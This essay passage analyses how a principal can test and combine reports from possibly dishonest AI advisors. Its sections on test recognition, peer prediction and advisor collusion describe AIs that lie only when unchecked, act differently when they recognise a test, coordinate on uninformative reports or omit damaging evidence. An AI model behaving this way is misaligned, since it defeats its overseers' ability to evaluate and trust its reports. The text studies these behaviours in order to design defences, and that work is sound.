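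Cheng and Hsiaw call such strategies doublespeak and show that they can be part of an equilibrium. Two receivers who see the same messages may disagree forever because they started with different beliefs about the sender. Letting receivers pay to check the fact doesn't make senders more honest in this model, since too few receivers check. If senders also care about their reputation, more of them tell the truth, but in some cases receivers get less information.

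The principal can tell a reversing sender from an honest one by asking about a library whose flaws she already knows. If she has past reports with their true outcomes, she can also fit a correction line as before, and a consistent reverser would give the line a negative slope. Neither method protects her from an AI that reverses only the reports she can't check.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

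An advisor may also want to hide that it knows nothing. Nabil Al-Najjar, Luciano Pomatto and Alvaro Sandroni are among the economists who have studied when a strategic expert can pass a test without any knowledge of the subject. The basic argument applies to any pass-or-fail test that uses only the forecasts and a fixed number of outcomes:

1. The principal doesn't want to reject a real expert, so she designs a test that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are.
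2. Imagine a game in which nature chooses the outcomes, the AI chooses a forecasting method, and the AI wins if it passes. If the AI knew the random process behind nature's choice, it could forecast with the true probabilities and win at least 95% of the time.
3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the AI can come as close as it likes to the same success rate without knowing the process, provided that it chooses its forecasting method at random in the right way.

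The ignorant AI can therefore pass almost as reliably as the expert, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Working out how to randomize may be very hard, but some tests are easy to pass without expertise. For example, a model that always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated.

The argument fails if the principal is willing to reject some honest experts. Suppose she passes only forecasters who give most updates a probability of being safe above 0.9 or below 0.1 and are right about nine in ten of those. If half the updates are safe, an AI that knows nothing else about them has almost no chance of passing a long test. An honest expert will almost certainly fail too if the subject is too unpredictable for anyone to be that sure. The principal therefore has to know roughly how predictable the subject is before she can set a test that an ignorant AI can't pass.

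### Testing an AI that may recognise the test

Tests of honesty have one advantage with AI systems, which is that a language model can meet each case in a fresh conversation, while a human advisor remembers earlier tests and usually knows when a decision is real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal who tests an AI that can't tell tests from real tasks.

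A simple calculation shows how useful this can be. Suppose the principal gives the AI 99 tests with known answers, withdraws it if it lies in any of them, and then uses it for one real decision. If the AI can't tell which case is real, it must lie with the same probability y in all of them. The chance that it passes every test and then lies when it matters is

(1 − y)⁹⁹ × y

This is at most 0.4%, which it reaches when y is 1/100. The limit holds whatever the AI wants, so the principal doesn't need to know its motives. Unlike the enemy in Sobel's model, this AI can't wait for the stakes to rise, because it has no way of knowing when they have.

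If the AI recognises some tests, it can behave well in those and lie more often in the rest. Suppose it recognises each test independently with a fixed probability and never mistakes a real case for a test:

| Share of tests that the AI recognises | Highest chance that it passes 99 tests and then lies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% |

If an AI recognises 90% of tests, 99 tests are about as useful as nine that it can't recognise. Current models recognise some tests. Developers and outside evaluators have found models remarking in their written reasoning that a task looked artificial, and a model could notice this without writing it down. A model could also respond to something no test contains, such as the name of a particular customer.

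The principal can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real cases whose outcomes she has since learned. She can also check a random sample of the AI's real decisions afterwards. Because these decisions are real, the AI can't tell in advance which ones she will check, but she may discover a lie only after it has caused harm.

Passing tests can raise α only so far if some dishonest advisors would pass them too. Suppose the principal assigns probability 0.80 to the AI being honest, 0.15 to it lying in tests and real cases alike, and 0.05 to it recognising every test and lying only in real cases. Enough clean tests rule out the AI that lies everywhere, and α rises to 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94. More tests of the same kind won't raise it further. She needs different evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings or of how its developer trained it.

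An assurance that a model is low-risk may not help much either. If it is based on the model not yet being capable of serious harm, it concerns competence, so it gives little evidence about α and may not hold for the next model. Even a model that poses no danger of catastrophe could favour its vendor when it assesses an update.

If the principal's evidence can't distinguish an α of 0.9 from one of 0.99, she should check whether she would make the same decision under both. In the earlier trust-region example, she would treat a report of 0.99 as a probability of 0.76 if α is 0.9 and 0.92 if α is 0.99, so an update that needs a probability of 0.8 would pass only under the higher α.

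## Consulting several advisors

A principal who can't tell how far to trust one AI can ask another. If both call an update safe, she may have good reason to be more confident than either of them, or none, depending on how likely they are to be wrong together. Her error model therefore has to cover combinations of reports, not just each report separately.

### Two honest reports of 0.8

Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, shows how much depends on where the opinions come from. An urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles. Someone marks one at random with invisible ink and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. An expert, Ivy, counts eight white marbles among the ten, so she reports a probability of 0.8 that the marked marble is white. The nine unmarked marbles then go back into the urn, and nine new ones drawn at random join the marked marble in the jar. Another expert,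 Zack, who hasn't heard Ivy's report, also counts eight white marbles and reports 0.8.

The principal can work out from each report what the expert saw. A jar with eight white marbles is four times as likely if the marked marble is white as if it is black, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Given the marked marble's colour, the two draws are independent, so she can multiply the ratios. Her odds go from 1 to 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of 0.94. If Zack had looked into the same jar as Ivy, his report would have added no information, and the principal should have stayed at 0.8.

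If both experts are calibrated and start from the principal's prior, that prior is all they share, so she can use the earlier formula for shared evidence, multiplying the experts' odds and dividing by the prior odds.

If her prior is 0.2, two reports of 0.8 raise her probability for the claim to 0.98. If her prior is 0.9, the same reports lower it to 0.64, because both experts have found evidence against the claim.

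Averaging would give 0.8 in each of these cases. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities removes some technical conflicts with Bayes' rule, as Weatherson explains, but it does not remove this one.

Most real experts share some of their evidence. Weatherson models this by replacing only some of the nine unmarked marbles before Zack looks. The exact answer is tedious to calculate, but he finds a good approximation. If k is the proportion of the evidence that is independent, the principal gives a weight of k to the answer for independent evidence and 1 − k to the geometric average, the one that uses log-odds. For two reports of 0.8, the results are:

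| Marbles replaced | Exact belief | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In another of his examples, one expert has all the other's evidence and more, but the principal doesn't know which expert that is. She should then roughly adopt whichever report is further from her prior, since a strong opinion usually reflects more evidence. If her prior is 0.5 and the reports are 0.6 and 0.9, she should believe about 0.9. This rule is risky if either expert might be dishonest, because an expert can gain influence by exaggerating.

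Sometimes she can combine reports by comparing the groups of cases they cover. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example that also works for software. Suppose three kinds of update are equally common. One calibrated AI gives a probability of 0.3 to kinds A and B and 0.7 to kind C. Another gives 0.1 to A and 0.6 to B and C. Since A and B average 0.3 and A alone is 0.1, B must be 0.5. Treating the two reports on B as independent evidence would give 0.46.

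### How independent AI systems are

Different companies train their AI systems on much of the same text, often with similar methods. Copies of one model differ only in the randomness of their answers, so asking several copies adds little beyond asking one copy several times.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On a set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong together 51 times, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel. The models are no longer current,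 and some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that most people didn't share.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. The same expression appears in the log-odds model for honest advisors. If the advisors are equally good and their errors are equally correlated, the principal should multiply their average log-odds by the effective number of votes. Nine independent reports of 0.8 would take her from even odds to 262,144 to 1. With Kohli's correlation, which is only a rough guide here because it measures right and wrong answers, they take her to about 20 to 1, or 0.95. However many such models she asked, she could never get past 0.97.

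More accurate models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors coincided. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

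The natural remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, then both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

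In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal activations, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose slightly. The calculation for two AIs that are each 90% accurate about software updates shows why the gain is small:

| Correlation between errors | Both call an unsafe update safe | Belief after two "safe" reports, even prior |
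|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.90 |

A more accurate second advisor may therefore help her more than a more unusual one.

### Advisors that share a motive

A shared motive among advisors can do more damage than shared errors. Suppose the principal asks two AIs from the same vendor. With probability 0.8 both are honest and make independent errors, and otherwise both always say "safe". One "safe" report raises her probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.77, but a second raises it only to 0.80. If the AIs came from separate vendors, and each was honest with probability 0.8 independently of the other, two "safe" reports would raise it to 0.92.

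Asking more AIs from the same vendor soon makes unanimous "safe" reports less convincing. If ten AIs all say "safe", her belief that the update is safe falls back to 0.71, because ten honest AIs with independent errors would all call a safe update "safe" only 35% of the time. Complete agreement therefore suggests that they are following a rule. If nine say "safe" and one says "unsafe", she can be almost certain that the update is safe, since the dissent proves that the AIs are honest. Real models make correlated errors, which makes honest agreement more common and therefore less suspicious.

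### Opposed biases

Strategic advisors who want different things can make each other's reports more informative. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth, and the second hears the first's advice. They prove that the decision-maker never benefits from consulting both experts if their biases run in the same direction, but always benefits if their biases are opposed. She doesn't learn everything in either case, though with opposed biases she can if the debate is extended to allow rebuttal.

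An example that is not from the paper shows how this can work. The principal must again choose what share of her computers to update. The right share is x, and the vendor's AI is biased toward a share 0.04 higher. When she consulted only that AI, its advice could narrow x only to one of four ranges, and her typical error was about 11 percentage points. Now she also consults a competitor's AI, which has the exact value of x and is biased toward a share 0.04 lower than x. The vendor's AI names a share. The competitor's AI can accept that share or replace it with any share at least 0.08 lower, and she follows the result.

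If the vendor's AI names x, the competitor's AI gains nothing by objecting, because x is 0.04 above its preferred share and an objection would cut the share to x − 0.08, which is 0.04 below. If the vendor's AI names a higher share, the competitor's AI does better by objecting, and the final share is then x − 0.04 or less. The vendor's AI prefers x to that, so it names x. This fails only when x is below 0.08, because the share cannot then be cut by 0.08. In those cases the vendor's AI says only that x is low, and she chooses 0.04. Her typical error is now less than one percentage point.

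If the second AI also wanted more installations, it would have no reason to object to an exaggeration. But opposed biases are not always better. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a principal who delegates the decision can benefit from a second expert with the same bias, and that the principal prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. Valsecchi also describes a model by Austen-Smith in which the experts have imperfect information and it makes little difference whether their biases are alike or opposed.

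### Asking each advisor a different question

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a decision has more than one dimension and the principal consults at least two advisors, full revelation is generally possible however large the advisors' biases. The principal lets each advisor influence the decision only in a direction in which that advisor has nothing to gain by misreporting.

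Suppose the principal must decide how many laptops and how many servers to update. One AI comes from a vendor that earns the same from every installation, and it wants 50 more of each than is right. The other comes from a laptop vendor and wants 50 extra laptops but the right number of servers. Both know the right numbers, and each one's loss is the squared distance from what it wants. She asks the laptop vendor's AI for the total number of machines and the other AI for the number of laptops, then subtracts to get the number of servers.

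If the general vendor's AI reports the number of laptops honestly, the laptop vendor's AI can change only the number of servers, which it wants to be right. If the laptop vendor's AI reports the total honestly, the general vendor's AI can only swap laptops for servers, which gains it nothing because it wants equally more of both. Honesty is therefore each AI's best response to an honest partner, even if they wanted 5,000 extra machines instead of 50. The method fails if both AIs are biased in the same direction, such as when both want equally more of everything. Battaglini's construction also needs a scale without limits, because otherwise a false report might imply something impossible, such as more laptops than machines.

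The result also depends on the experts knowing the truth exactly. In 2004 Battaglini showed that if they observe it with independent errors, full revelation is impossible, however many experts or dimensions there are. In the example, the principal would want both AIs' estimates of the number of laptops, to average out their errors. But the laptop vendor's AI has a reason to exaggerate if it can influence that number, so she has to choose between using all the information and getting honest answers.

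Errors also weaken schemes with a single dimension. If both advisors knew the truth, the decision maker could threaten to choose something they both dislike whenever their reports differed. With errors, even honest reports often differ, so she would often punish honest advisors.

### Competition between AI providers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether a user can do well when several companies offer AIs and none of them shares her aims. Much like the sender in Bayesian persuasion, each company commits to a conversation rule, which specifies how its AI responds to anything she might say. The user knows these rules, talks to the AIs and then acts.

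The main assumption is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs approximately matches hers, meaning that her payoff lies close to the convex hull of theirs. With all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the average, after adding a constant, must be within ε of her payoff for every action and every state of the world. For example, each drug company's medical AI might want the best treatment for the patient but also favour the company's own drug. If every treatment is a drug owned by one of these companies, and they all gain equally from a sale, the average adds the same bonus to every treatment, so the biases cancel and ε is 0.

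Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2ε. This version of the result requires that a perfectly aligned AI could teach her the best action. The proof is short:

1. Suppose one company switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. The user would learn her best action, and would take the same action whichever company had switched.
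2. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching.
3. The weighted average of the companies' payoffs therefore wouldn't rise if one of them switched. Since this average is always within ε of the user's payoff (apart from the constant), she can't be missing more than 2ε.

The user doesn't need to know the weights. If she instead evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the best one, the guarantee holds even if a perfectly aligned AI couldn't teach her the best action.

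Reading several biased sources isn't enough without competition between them. In one of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up to hers. If each designs his evidence as though the other didn't exist, her expected payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without hearing any evidence. If they take each other into account, she gets 2, the highest possible payoff.

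The experiments mostly tested the assumption about averages. The researchers had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios, treated its ratings as the user's values, and used 100 rewordings of its prompt to represent 100 imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI. With people's film ratings as the target, the reduction was over 70%, but an unweighted average did worse than the best single AI. Weighted averages of language models' answers matched individual people's survey responses better than any single model did. In small simulated markets of up to six AIs, the user always got at least what the theorem guarantees, and adding a second AI usually helped a lot.

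These results show that suitable weights often exist in the cases tested, but not that real companies' interests cancel out. One argument for the assumption is that developers try to match the user's values and err in random directions. Under the paper's formula, a user facing a decision with two options and two states would then need 254 independently developed AIs to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the formula assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero, which is hard to believe given the measurements of shared mistakes.

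Averaging doesn't cancel a bias that all the companies share. If every medical AI gains 0.2 whenever the patient takes any drug instead of none, every weighted average contains the same 0.2. The best constant correction is half of that, so ε is 0.1 and the guarantee allows the user to lose 0.2, the full size of the bias. Competition may also create such biases. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for success with audiences made them misaligned. If customers reward flattery, for example, every company has a reason to supply it.

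Collusion invalidates the proof's second step, which assumes that each company decides alone. Suppose a small company would gain $1 million by revealing that its drug is better, and a large competitor would lose $10 million as a result. The large company could pay the small one $2 million to keep quiet, and both would be better off than if the user had learned the truth. If one owner controlled both AIs, the user would in effect have a single advisor.

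*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users with different aims. Its weaker condition allows for companies that care only about how many users take a particular action.

### When nobody learns the truth

The payments for forecasts described earlier depend on the outcome, which the principal may never learn. She can instead pay one AI according to how well its report predicts another AI's report, a method called peer prediction.

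Suppose two AIs each examine an update with 90% accuracy and independent errors, and half of all updates are safe. If one AI's signal indicates that the update is safe, the other's does too with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The principal therefore treats each AI's report of "safe" as a forecast that the other will say "safe" with probability 0.82, and a report of "unsafe" as a forecast of 0.18. She penalizes each AI by the squared error of its forecast. If the other AI is honest, the expected penalty is 0.15 for an honest report and 0.56 for a false one. Honesty by both AIs is therefore an equilibrium, even though the principal never finds out which updates were safe.

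In another equilibrium, both AIs always say "safe", which tells her nothing. Each is then penalized only 0.03, so both do better than in the previous equilibrium.

She can remove this temptation by asking about many updates. She gives an AI 1 point when its report matches the other AI's report on the same update, and takes away 1 point when its report on one update matches the other AI's report on a different update. Honest AIs average 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 points, while AIs that always say "safe" get 1 − 1 = 0.

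But the AIs can still earn more by coordinating on something irrelevant than by reporting honestly. If both say "safe" whenever the version number is even, they always match on the same update and match half the time on different ones, which earns them 0.5. Two copies of one model might settle on such a rule without communicating. The principal can deter this by finding out whether some updates are actually safe and paying for reports on those by the same formula, with the truth in place of the other AI's report. Honest AIs then earn 0.4 on the checked updates, while AIs using the version-number rule earn nothing. She would have to check at least 31% of updates for honest AIs to earn more overall, or about 4% if she paid ten times as much for reports on the checked updates.

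If language models that get a hard question wrong usually choose the same wrong answer, as they did on Colombian law, a model that knows the right answer may get a higher reward by giving the common wrong one. Training on such rewards could therefore teach models to repeat shared misconceptions.

Agreement between models is also a poor guide to which ones to trust. Kohli tried weighting votes by accuracy and a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Even with access to the correct answers, the methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel had lost to correlated errors.

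A check for contradictions can prove that some shared errors exist, even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. A model that has learned to be consistent could therefore pass while making just as many mistakes.

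### Paying for explanations

The principal can deal with shared evidence more directly by asking each advisor for its reasons. Suppose two AIs, both starting from even odds, each report odds of 4 to 1 that an update is safe. Both relied on the same test results, which favour safety by 2 to 1. One also read the code and the other read customers' reports, and each of these favours safety by another 2 to 1. The combined odds should be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. From the reported odds alone, the principal couldn't tell this case from one in which the AIs shared all their evidence (0.80) or none of it (0.94).

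In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) design payments for such explanations. Experts report in turn to a supervisor, and each can see the earlier reports. The supervisor states a new probability after each report. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays the supervisor for accuracy and each expert for how much its report improved the supervisor's forecast, using the logarithmic score.

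In the example, the second AI raises the supervisor's probability that the update is safe from 0.80 to 0.89. It gains log(0.89/0.80), about 0.11, if the update is safe and loses about 0.59 if it is not, for an average gain of about 0.03. An AI that only repeated the earlier evidence would leave the forecast at 0.80 and gain nothing, so copies of one model would gain little by all advising the supervisor.

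Explaining takes effort, and an expert may be able to change the supervisor's belief just as much by stating only a probability. The supervisor therefore has to commit in advance to ignoring any report without an explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues show that truthfully reporting their beliefs and reasons is then an equilibrium for the experts. They also discuss a version for questions whose answers nobody learns.

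Unlike their experts, a vendor's AI has a stake in what the principal decides, so it might leave the worst test result out of its explanation if an installation is worth more to it than the payment. An explanation still helps her, because she can check the test results it cites and ask another vendor's AI what is missing.
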